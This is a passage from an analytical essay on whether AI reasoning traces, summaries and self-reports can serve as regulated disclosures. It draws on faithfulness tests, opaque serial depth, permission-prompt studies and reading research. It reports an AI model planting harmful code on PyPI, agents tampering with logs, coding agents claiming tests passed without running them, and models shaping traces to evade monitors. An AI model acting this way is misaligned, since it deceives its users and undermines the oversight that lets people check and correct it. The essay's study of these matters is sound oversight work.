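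Anthropic then found more leaks. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a newsletter post, quotes the company's August estimates, which now put the figure for Mythos Preview at 5.1% of episodes. Newer models also had leaks, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at 2.7% of episodes. Anthropic admitted that it had thought almost all the sources of leakage were gone before it found others. According to the newsletter, Anthropic believes the leaks substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, though it found no evidence that the traces had become less faithful.

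OpenAI made the same kind of mistake. It checked past training with a system it had built to detect graded traces, and found that some of its automatic graders had been able to read the traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts in part of the training. OpenAI concluded that this had probably done little harm, since seeing the traces had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant. When OpenAI retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error, the model got the same monitorability score.

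In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer mostly agreed and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the accident had caused him. His remaining worry is about rare events. If one in a thousand of the affected traces mentioned a dangerous goal, and the grader marked down only those, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. He put the chance of some such suppression at perhaps 3%. The public evidence can't rule it out, partly because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons.

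He also thought the evidence would do nothing to convince someone who assumed that OpenAI had selected it to reassure readers. This matters for regulation because a company's report on how it trained its model is itself a disclosure, and the company has the usual reasons to word it carefully.

### Why products show summaries

The Social Science Research Council gives two reasons why OpenAI hid the raw traces of its first reasoning models. OpenAI feared that showing customers the traces would give it an incentive to clean them up in training, which might teach the model to stop writing down its bad thoughts. But without any cleaning up, the traces could contain unsafe material. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares an ungraded trace to a private space where the model isn't punished for what it thinks.

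The other reason was competition. A rival can train a cheaper model on another model's traces, which is called distillation. Showing a summary instead deals with both problems, because the developer can tidy the summary without changing the trace, and a rival learns less from the summary than from the trace.

Competition seems to have strongly influenced how much reasoning companies show. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed users the full reasoning traces of its R1 model, which was so popular that Western companies came under pressure to do the same. In June 2025, the Social Science Research Council still described Anthropic as the most open of the developers it compared, because Anthropic showed its models' full reasoning. Anthropic now gives developers only summaries, and thezvi says users can't see more because of the need to prevent distillation.

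Summaries may protect the trace, but they give the customer the text most exposed to editing. The furniture company's lawyer could have written the householder's one-line summary that the agent compared four quotes on price and cover and chose the best value. Outsiders also can't easily check a summary against a trace they aren't allowed to see.

### Should companies publish raw traces?

The Frontier Model Forum doesn't recommend publishing raw reasoning traces. It says developers should be free to keep traces faithful without outside pressure to "sanitize" or "curate" them for the public. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to publish. They note that users who could see traces could report problems, but that developers might then train the traces to look safe and to avoid legal and reputational trouble.

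The Forum's members have commercial reasons to prefer this conclusion, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Baker and colleagues' experiments support part of it by showing what can happen when a developer trains on traces. That publishing traces would lead developers to train on them is still a prediction, though a plausible one given what companies did to their annual reports. DeepSeek's openness could in principle provide a test, but its models differ from its competitors' in so many other ways that a simple comparison would prove little.

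Keeping traces secret doesn't fully protect them either. Anthropic and OpenAI both graded traces by accident while showing customers only summaries. A developer could publish its traces and promise not to train on them, but it would then have to accept every embarrassing line, and outsiders would struggle to check that it had kept the promise.

The Social Science Research Council wants full traces for businesses that use AI in critical work, enough data for safety researchers to test their methods, and decision processes that regulators can audit. This proposal doesn't let everyone see everything, so the Forum's objection is much weaker against it. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement won't give a trace to the press or use it to train a competing model, and she can check whether the summaries match the traces.

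Some pressure to adapt the trace would remain if an auditor's findings could lead to a fine. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that disclosers write for whichever reader matters to them, and an auditor would matter a great deal. A regulator could reduce this pressure by basing fines on what the agent did, or on the developer's failure to keep the trace, rather than on unpleasant content in the trace.

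For ordinary customers, the Forum has the better argument. If the householder could read the raw trace, she might find the sentence about the drains and complain. The developer's easiest response would be to train its agents not to write such sentences. The next customer would then lose her drain cover too, with no record of it in the trace.

Companies can also publish individual traces after something goes wrong. Anthropic did this after Claude Mythos 5 worked hard to plant harmful code on PyPI, a public website where programmers get most of their Python software. In its trace, the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Anthropic pointed out that there was clear evidence it was on the real internet, and that its actions were consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic altered the transcript to make the simulation less believable, the model still took offensive actions. Because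 Anthropic released the full transcript, outsiders can judge whether to believe the trace.

Releasing a few transcripts like this puts much less pressure on training than publishing them all, but the company decides which ones people see. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, lists questions about Anthropic's security incidents that the company had not fully answered, including what the models' reasoning traces show.

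## Whether the trace reports what the agent did

A lender that states an annual percentage rate of 7.2% knows whether the figure is right, and a regulator can check it against the loan contract. An AI company cannot establish the causes of a model's choice in this way. They lie somewhere in billions of internal calculations, which nobody can yet read well enough to identify what determined the choice. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies those calculations, wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

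A trace can therefore mislead without anyone lying. The householder's agent might favour an insurer because the name appeared often in its training data, then write that it chose on price. The company doesn't know the real cause, and the model may not have access to it either, since it produces its stated reasons one token at a time, like any other text. A law against false statements works well enough for interest rates but is hard to apply here.

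Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer or action. A trace can be unfaithful because it gives a wrong reason or leaves out a real one, and most of the evidence concerns omissions.

### Testing a trace with a planted hint

Nobody can look up the real cause of a model's answer, so researchers introduce a cause themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, note its answer, then ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the trace mentions the hint.

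Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model gets 200 questions and switches to the suggested answer on 60 of them when hints are added. If 15 of those 60 traces mention the hint, the model scores 15/60, or 25%. But models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. If 10 of the 60 switches would have happened without the hints, the hints caused only 50, and the score could be as high as 15/50, or 30%.

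Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known early version of this test in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The test counts omissions and doesn't show whether a model hid the hint or had no need to write it down. FoxxeLabs' *Cross-Industry AI Safety Coalition Warns of Shrinking Window for AI Reasoning Oversight* therefore reads too much into these figures when it takes them as a sign that such models "routinely hide their reasoning chains". Both models are also long out of date.

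Following a hint takes very little reasoning, so the test provides little evidence about whether an agent could leave a forty-step plan out of its trace. But much of the householder's worry is about small influences. A "recommended" badge on an insurer's website could sway her agent as easily as the professor's remark, and might never appear in the trace. The test also requires researchers to plant the cause themselves, so nobody can use it to score the trace of a past purchase.

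### Why hard tasks have forced models to write

Traces looked more trustworthy on harder problems. AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?* describes a 2023 study in which Lanham and colleagues found that models' answers depended more on their traces when the models were smaller or the tasks harder. AI Digest calls this "faithfulness by necessity". The finding is consistent with Korbak and colleagues' working-memory argument.

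Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the argument into a number. Their measure ignores how much calculation a model does and counts how many steps have to wait for one another. Adding up eight insurance premiums takes seven additions, but with enough helpers it takes only three rounds, because four pairs can go first, then two, then one. (In general, n numbers take log₂ n rounds, rounded up.) Extra helpers are useless when each calculation needs the result of the one before. The number of rounds is the depth:

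Depth(f) = the minimum, over all circuits C that compute f, of the longest path through C

The function that the model computes is f, and a circuit is an arrangement of simple operations, such as adding two numbers. The definition takes the minimum because a wasteful circuit could use more rounds than necessary. It also limits the circuit's size, which rules out a table listing the output for every possible input. Finding the minimum is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues take a circuit that computes f and report its depth as an upper bound.

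Opaque serial depth is the largest number of steps a model can take in sequence between one point that people can read and the next. Every token in an ordinary language model is readable, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of one run through the layers. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bound is 4,490 steps for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 times as many parameters. The largest model's bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens, so doubling the text adds only 20 steps. An agent that reads twice as many insurance policies can do almost no more unwritten reasoning in sequence before it writes a token, but each token it writes gives it another full run through the layers.

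Other designs would remove this limit. A recurrent network passes internal results from token to token, so its opaque depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. Some researchers have proposed models that feed their internal state back in instead of a word, which would increase the depth much further. With a permanent memory that nobody can read, the depth would have no limit.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, refines a block of text over several passes instead of writing it token by token. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma model if people can't interpret what it carries from one pass to the next, and at 1.1 times if they can. A developer who wanted a low number could get one by assuming that people can interpret it.

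### A number that companies could report

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, try to settle this question in advance. They count a point in the calculation as readable if the model first learned to produce material there that people understand, such as text or code, and the developer has not since added new kinds of output or altered the model to treat those outputs as another kind of data. Anyone who knows the design and the training plan can then work out the model's opaque serial depth before training begins. This depth has grown slowly in recent years among models with downloadable weights.

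The drawback of this clear definition is that ordinary training doesn't affect a model's depth. A developer could penalise a model's traces until they were unreadable, and its depth would stay the same. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend depth as a complement to direct tests of monitorability.

Redwood Research, where Sheffield and colleagues did this work, wants AI companies to publish the rough range of depths across their models. Its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) covers all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes prototypes that a company uses only internally, partly because it is easier to abandon a bad design early. Outside evaluators would verify the reports. They wouldn't need to see the designs, since interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers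 might be enough. A company could also state its depth as a multiple of an openly available model's depth.

Under the proposal, companies would also share their evidence on monitorability regularly, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. They would publish a policy explaining which designs they think could allow much more unwritten reasoning, what evidence would convince them that such a design was safe to monitor, and how they plan to trade performance against monitorability.

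Opaque serial depth is this field's closest equivalent to an annual percentage rate. The company can know the figure, an outsider can check it, and everyone can calculate it the same way. But it measures how much reasoning a model could leave unwritten, and two models with the same depth may use that capacity very differently.

After critics raised concerns about the design of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist recently announced that the depth of the company's current frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", according to Sheffield and colleagues. If that is right, depth has changed little in three and a half years, even though models can now do much more without writing out their reasoning.

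### Harder problems with nothing written down

Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute gave models mathematics problems and looked at how hard a problem each could solve without writing out any working. The Chinese outlet iFeng Tech (2026) gives the figures in its account of their December report. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model in the earlier tests had got past problems of about 6 minutes. (The minutes measure the difficulty of the problems and have nothing to do with how long the model takes.)

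A separate test on a wider range of puzzles gave a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the set. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

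Ordinary progress seems to be part of the explanation. In November, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that models get better at unwritten reasoning as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Some design changes also improve unwritten reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their traces. draganover (2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all the leading developers to publish how perplexity and unwritten reasoning are related in their own models.

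This is a problem for a rule on readable reasoning, because lowering perplexity is a large part of how developers make models better at almost everything, and a regulator can't forbid it as misconduct. Consumer disclosure doesn't really have this problem. A loan's annual percentage rate stays just as informative when the bank hires more capable staff, whereas a company could comply with the same rule on traces for five years and disclose less of the reasoning each year.

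In less than 40 minutes, a competent person could compare two home insurance policies and decide that an exclusion didn't matter. The comparison is loose, because insurance isn't competition mathematics, but it is no longer safe to assume that the householder's agent has to write down a decision like the one about the drains.

### How well models can control what they write

Leaving something out of a trace on purpose is different from leaving it out because there was no need to write it. Researchers test whether models can do it on purpose by telling them what their traces must look like and checking whether they comply.

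In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported reassuring results from testing 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lower-case letters. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Telling them that somebody was monitoring the trace raised compliance only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, while models that reasoned for longer had less.

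OpenAI called the test an early warning and promised to report the scores for its new models. Within six months, it reported in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model could control its trace in ways that made detection less likely, if someone told it about the monitoring or asked it to evade detection. The Stack quoted Tomek Korbak, a researcher on the March study, as "deeply worried by the trend", because monitoring traces "has no good substitute now". Taylor and colleagues then found in December that recent models in general are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to.

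Studies have found different effects of reinforcement learning on a model's control over its trace. In the March study, one model's control fell by more than a factor of ten during this training, but Wang and colleagues found in November that the training can increase control. The March result comes from a small open model whose reinforcement learning covered only mathematics, while a developer's full training programme rewards many other things, perhaps including following instructions closely. That might explain the difference, though neither study proves it. An earlier paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. This is compatible with the November result, because a model may gain control over its trace but seldom use it.

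In March, models had less control over what appeared in longer traces, and in December iFeng Tech reported that they still could not easily keep specified content out of traces of tens of thousands of words. OpenAI likewise suggests that the risk with Astra may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. An investigator therefore has better grounds for trusting a long trace from a hard task than a short one from an easy task. Unfortunately, the insurance purchase is an easy task, like most errands people will hand to agents.

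All these tests measure what models can do when told to. Taylor and colleagues give no figures on how often models shape their traces in ordinary use, and OpenAI says its findings about Astra come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. Across OpenAI's tests, Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules. A model whose violations are harder to detect may therefore also commit fewer of them, and the evidence doesn't yet show which of these differences matters more.

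Researchers also can't easily check whether a trace is accurate by watching the agent, because models increasingly notice when they are being watched. According to iFeng Tech, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of the episodes of one evaluation, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less reasoning once they learn that a monitor is watching.

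### What 5,851 coding sessions left out of their reports

Most people will judge an agent by its self-report. Unlike a trace, a self-report consists largely of claims about actions, which the action log records. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares self-reports with action logs, using a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents in their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of the sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

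Each session could leave up to three records: the plan the agent stated, the log of what it did, and the self-report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to split the reports into separate claims, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Omission is the share of actions left without a match:

Omission = 1 − (actions that some claim refers to) / (all actions in the log)

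The log of the householder's purchase has eight entries. The claim that her new policy is in place matches one of them, the signature. The claim that she saves $310 for similar cover matches none. Seven of the eight entries therefore match no claim, so the omission rate is 87.5%.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports left out an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions across the 5,115 sessions where they could calculate this. They also gave each report, without the log, to a language model and asked it to reconstruct which types of action the agent had taken. The reconstructions scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match with the log.

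The headline figure sounds worse than it is, because each claim in a report can match only one action. "I read all the test files" counts as one action even if the agent opened twelve. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, so such a report could cover at most 4/59 of the log, or about 7%. Readers also don't want a report as long as the log. A regulator should worry more that readers can't take a sparse report as a sign of trouble. The reports were about equally sparse whether or not the work was sound, with omission only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

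Agents never carried out about 28% of the steps they had planned. When an agent kept to its plan, its report tended to match the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more the sequence of actions in its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done (a rank correlation of 0.55). The study doesn't establish why this happens, or show that agents intend to mislead. Still, self-reports are least reliable when an agent departs from its plan, which is when the user most needs to know what happened.

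Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not reliably measure how many claims in the reports were unsupported. They used a language model to judge the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, then checked it by hand-coding 99 of those claims without seeing its verdicts. The model classified 67% of the 99 claims as supported, while the researchers classified only 36% as supported. The two sets of verdicts agreed on 56% of the claims, but 45% agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They therefore concluded only that the true share of unsupported claims among all claims is probably higher than the model's estimate of 35%.

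This failure matters to anyone drafting a rule, because having one AI check another's self-report against the log is an obvious way to enforce honesty cheaply, and here the checker was far too lenient. The finding of omission still holds, since a lenient checker finds too many matches and so understates omission.

In one hand-coded example, an agent reported "All tests pass" when its log contained searches through the test files but no test run. In another, an agent said it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log contained no push. A simple program could have caught both unsupported claims by searching each log for one command. All of this evidence comes from coding, where logs are unusually complete. Self-reports about shopping or paperwork might be more or less reliable.

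### Which texts a rule can check

The action log is the natural standard for checking the other three texts, provided the agent can't alter it, which can no longer be assumed. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and Greenblatt (2026) reports that these agents had tried to tamper with logs to pass off cheating as success. Henry quotes METR's finding that agents had successfully altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and its caution that it might have missed better attempts. A rule should therefore require companies to store logs where the agent can't write to them. In commerce, the other party often has its own record anyway, as the householder's insurer does of the quote, the application and the signature.

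If the log is sound, a regulator can check every action that a self-report claims. Checking actions isn't enough to verify claims about results. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each of these claims to the action that verified it, and marking those for which the log contains no such action. "Similar cover" would be marked because the log contains no comparison of the new policy with the old one. Anyone who then opened the new policy would find that it lacks drain cover.

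Readers can partly check the trace summary in the same way. The claim that the agent compared four quotes on cover looks doubtful if the log shows that it opened only two sets of terms. But even a summary that matches its trace perfectly may misreport what the agent did, because the trace itself may be wrong.

Much of the trace can be checked too. The policy document shows that backed-up drains are excluded, and the log shows that the agent opened the document. But no record shows whether the agent left out drain cover because it thought the householder cared most about price. To test that reason, somebody would have to run the agent again many times, telling it that she cares about cover, and see whether it spends the extra $90. If it still leaves out drain cover, the stated reason looks doubtful.

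Such an experiment needs the same model, and companies retire models quickly. After the Hugging Face attack, METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. If a rule requires companies to keep traces so that investigators can learn an agent's reasons, it should also require companies to keep the model for as long.

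## Whether people read what they are shown

Even a specific and true trace helps nobody if nobody reads it. In an earlier hypothetical example, one householder in ten read the trace. The share of customers who read the texts that sellers already show them can be far lower.

### Shoppers who open the licence

Software buyers normally have to accept a licence agreement, which sets out how they may use the program and what the seller owes them if it fails. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence, and most of those read only a small part of it. A required text with that few readers would improve about one decision in a thousand if the other five conditions each held 95% of the time.

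Bakos and colleagues describe the method in their 2009 working paper, which used a slightly smaller sample. American households had let a research company record the address of every page they visited and how long they stayed. These records are better evidence than a survey, because people claim to read more than they do. In one survey cited in the paper, 60% of 147 students said they read or skimmed parts of a contract before agreeing to it.

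The working paper counted a licence as opened if the shopper stayed on the page for at least one second. The median stay was 29 seconds. The average licence had about 2,300 words and would have taken eight to ten minutes to read, so a typical visitor had time for perhaps 130 words. The sample left out companies that showed the licence at the checkout and made buyers click "I agree", so the figures describe people who had to look for the licence. However, Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* used the same kind of browsing data and found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it.

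Some economists think a few readers may be enough to protect the rest. A seller usually can't tell careful buyers from careless ones, so it might offer everyone decent terms to avoid losing the careful ones. This informed-minority hypothesis could also apply to agents if the few users who read traces switched providers when they found something bad.

Bakos and colleagues estimated how large the minority would have to be. Let p be the price of a program, c the cost to the seller of offering good terms, and r the share of buyers who read the licence. Suppose that all the readers leave if the terms are bad, and ignore the seller's other costs. With good terms the seller earns p − c per potential buyer, and with bad terms it earns p × (1 − r). Good terms therefore pay only if:

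r ≥ c / p

Bakos and colleagues used the prices that software companies charge for technical support to estimate that good terms cost around 20% of the software's price. At that cost, at least a fifth of buyers would have to read the licence for readers alone to give sellers a reason to offer good terms, and that is about 200 times as many as did. Far fewer readers would be enough for a term that costs the seller almost nothing, and sellers may also behave well to protect their reputations, so the result doesn't prove that the terms were bad. But word of mouth about licences was rare too. Across 148,552 visits to the software companies' sites, only three shoppers looked up information about a licence on any of 25 popular consumer and technology sites.

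An informed minority of readers would find it even harder to protect everyone else with reasoning traces than with software licences. Every buyer of a program gets the same licence, so one careful reader can warn all the others. An agent, however, writes a new trace for each task. Someone who studies the trace of her own insurance purchase may learn something about the agent's habits, but she won't find out that her neighbour has lost insurance cover for drains.

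### One long text, or too many texts

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's two complaints, that single texts are too long and that separate texts pile up, call for different remedies.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested whether people read privacy policies and terms of service. They invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its privacy policy would have taken about half an hour to read, and 74% of participants skipped it by choosing a "quick join" option. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Everyone saw the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them. These terms let NameDrop share data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. About 98% of participants missed these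 clauses.

People might take more care when buying insurance than when joining a network for a study, because the decision is more serious. The few who refused the terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted, although the study can't show whether reading made them refuse or suspicion made them read. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also found that participants who felt more overloaded with information tended to read less.

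A shorter policy would help with this problem, but it would do little about the number of policies. In the late 2000s, the privacy policy of a popular website typically took ten minutes to read, and an American internet user visited perhaps 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each policy once would have taken her about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. Skimming each policy for the answer to one simple question would still have taken around 154 hours. A company that cut its policy to one minute would have saved her nine minutes a year. No single company can do much to reduce the total, and neither can a regulator with power over only one kind of document.

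Under these conditions it often makes sense not to read. Reading is worth a person's time only if:

q × d × L > t × w

Here q is the chance that the text contains something that would change her decision, d is the chance that she notices it, L is what she gains by noticing, t is the time it takes to read, and w is what an hour of her time is worth. As an invented example, suppose the trace of the insurance purchase has 2,400 words and takes the householder ten minutes to read, and she values her time at $24 an hour. Reading it costs her $4. If one such trace in a hundred contains a sign of a problem, she would notice it half the time, and noticing would save her $300 on average, then reading is worth only $1.50, so she should skip it. If something made her suspect that this purchase was unusual, and the chance of a problem rose to one in ten, reading would be worth $15.

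Software shoppers behaved roughly as this rule predicts. They opened the licences of small companies more often than those of big ones, and the licences of free programs, which can look suspicious, more often than those of paid programs. Even so, hardly anybody opened any of them. The rule covers only the reader's own benefit. If her complaint would have led the developer to fix the agent for everyone, skipping the trace may make sense for her even though it leaves other customers worse off.

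### How long a trace takes to read

Agents can produce text much faster than any company's legal department. At 240 words a minute, a 30,000-word trace takes 125 minutes to read. Someone who gives an agent four such tasks in a day would need more than eight hours to read the traces, which is probably longer than some of the tasks would take her to do herself. Actual reading would be slower, because 240 words a minute is a speed for ordinary prose, and traces are seldom as orderly.

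*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes how people looked for errors in reasoning traces. Many found the traces too long and repetitive, and several complained that there was no summary. They lost track of the reasoning when the model corrected itself or returned to an earlier step. Some checked the initial plan, some went straight to the main assumptions and results, and others watched for repetition as a sign of trouble. They asked for shorter texts that highlighted the assumptions and turning points.

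A rule on readable reasoning faces a trade-off, because investigators have the most reason to trust very long traces, which no customer will read.

### Do users open traces at all?

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often users open a trace or a trace summary. The closest evidence is a remark by Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team, who wrote on Hacker News in April 2026 that Claude Code had stopped showing the model's thinking in its interface "since most people don't look at it". Leaving out the summaries also made Claude Code respond faster, and users could turn them back on in the settings.

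Anthropic presumably has data behind this, but Cherny gave no number. Some people who replied said they did read the thinking. One stopped the agent when he saw it heading in the wrong direction, though he mostly read the thinking after a failure, to work out what had gone wrong and how to fix it. Another realised from the reasoning that he had left something out of his instructions. A third had set up programs to watch for words such as "pragmatic", which in his experience meant the agent was about to take a shortcut. Programmers who post on Hacker News about Claude Code are far keener than the average customer, so their replies show only that some people find the text useful.

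A company could easily measure how often users open the reasoning it shows them, because it already knows when a user expands a section of its interface. A regulator could ask for that figure before requiring anyone to display more text.

### Permission prompts

There is far more evidence on permission prompts, the short messages in which an agent asks whether it may run a command or change a file, than on reasoning traces. Unlike a trace, a prompt is only a line or two long, stops the work until the user answers, and describes an action rather than the reasons for it. If people don't read even these prompts, they seem unlikely to read a long trace that they are free to ignore. But someone who opens a trace has chosen to do so and may pay more attention, so the research on prompts is only indirect evidence about traces.

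Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. We can't conclude from these rates that people aren't reading the prompts, because someone who reads every word would still approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that reviews each action in place of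 the user, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It caught 800 that the testers had approved, and they caught 6 that it had allowed, so both stopped 137 and 110 got past both.

People also did worse as the prompts accumulated, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, but a fall this large is what one would expect if people were getting tired of clicking. Fatigue can't fully explain the misses, because people let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

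Anthropic has a clear interest in this result. It published the figures to explain why the classifier, instead of the user, would now review actions by default. The change lets agents run longer without interruption, and the company advertises that business customers who use it ship about 25% more code changes. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Anthropic's earlier post was more modest about the classifier, reporting that it had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent did more than its user wanted, and warning that it was no "drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high. The August experiment compared the classifier with what people do in practice, not with careful review.

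People did better in a study from outside the company. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and files. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, a second left the decisions to an AI reviewer, and a third wrote rules in advance for which kinds of action the agent could always take, never take, or take only after asking.

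Yan's figures imply that people who judged every action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach and the AI reviewer about 54%, a gap too small to show that either did better. The group with rules blocked only about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then said yes when the agent asked. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Some participants may have read the request and liked the idea, so an approval doesn't necessarily mean that someone failed to read it.

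Yan's participants blocked 60%, while Anthropic's testers stopped less than 14%. Three differences might explain the gap, though the studies varied in too many ways at once to identify the cause. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, so they had less time to get bored. More than a third of the actions they saw were overreach, so they soon had reason to be suspicious, whereas Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command among many routine ones. Yan's prompts also described each action in everyday language. An agent's real mistakes are much more like the rare dangerous command in Anthropic's test than the frequent overreach in Yan's.

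The wording of approval prompts probably matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often approval works.

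### What experienced users do instead

Many people eventually stop answering permission prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any code to run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

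Anthropic had seen the same trend earlier in the year. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction.

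Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be right, but there are other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have been changing the settings to suit themselves. A turn without approval prompts can also run longer, which leaves more time to interrupt it. The people who stayed for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who quit.

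People supervise AI agents less on complex tasks than on simple ones. In Anthropic's sample of actions from its other business customers, 87% of those on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex tasks.

### Why people push back on plans

Claude Code can also show users a plan before it starts work, and they reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This contrast suggests that the same people can pay attention to some texts and approve others with little scrutiny.

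A rejection rate doesn't measure reading directly. Plans may contain more mistakes than single commands, and a user may reject a decent plan because that is the easiest way to ask for a change. People who ask for a plan have already decided the task deserves some thought. Still, it would be hard to turn down 39% of plans without looking at them.

Several differences could explain why plans get more attention than prompts. A user sees one plan per task but dozens of prompts, and she sees the plan before the work begins, when it is easy to change. The plan also concerns what she wants, which she knows best, whereas a prompt may show a command she can't interpret. Developers gave similar reasons in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study that interviewed 18 people who use coding agents and surveyed another 115. It found that how closely they check an agent depends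 on how much they trust it, how important the task is, how rushed they are and what could go wrong. Salerno and colleagues warn that software shouldn't treat repeated clicks on "approve" as a lasting preference, because the user may be tired.

A plan takes little time to read and has a good chance of containing something the user would want to change. The same is true of a trace that someone opens after a failure, when she already knows there is a problem to find. A trace from an apparently successful purchase is long, and most of the time it would contain nothing the user needed.

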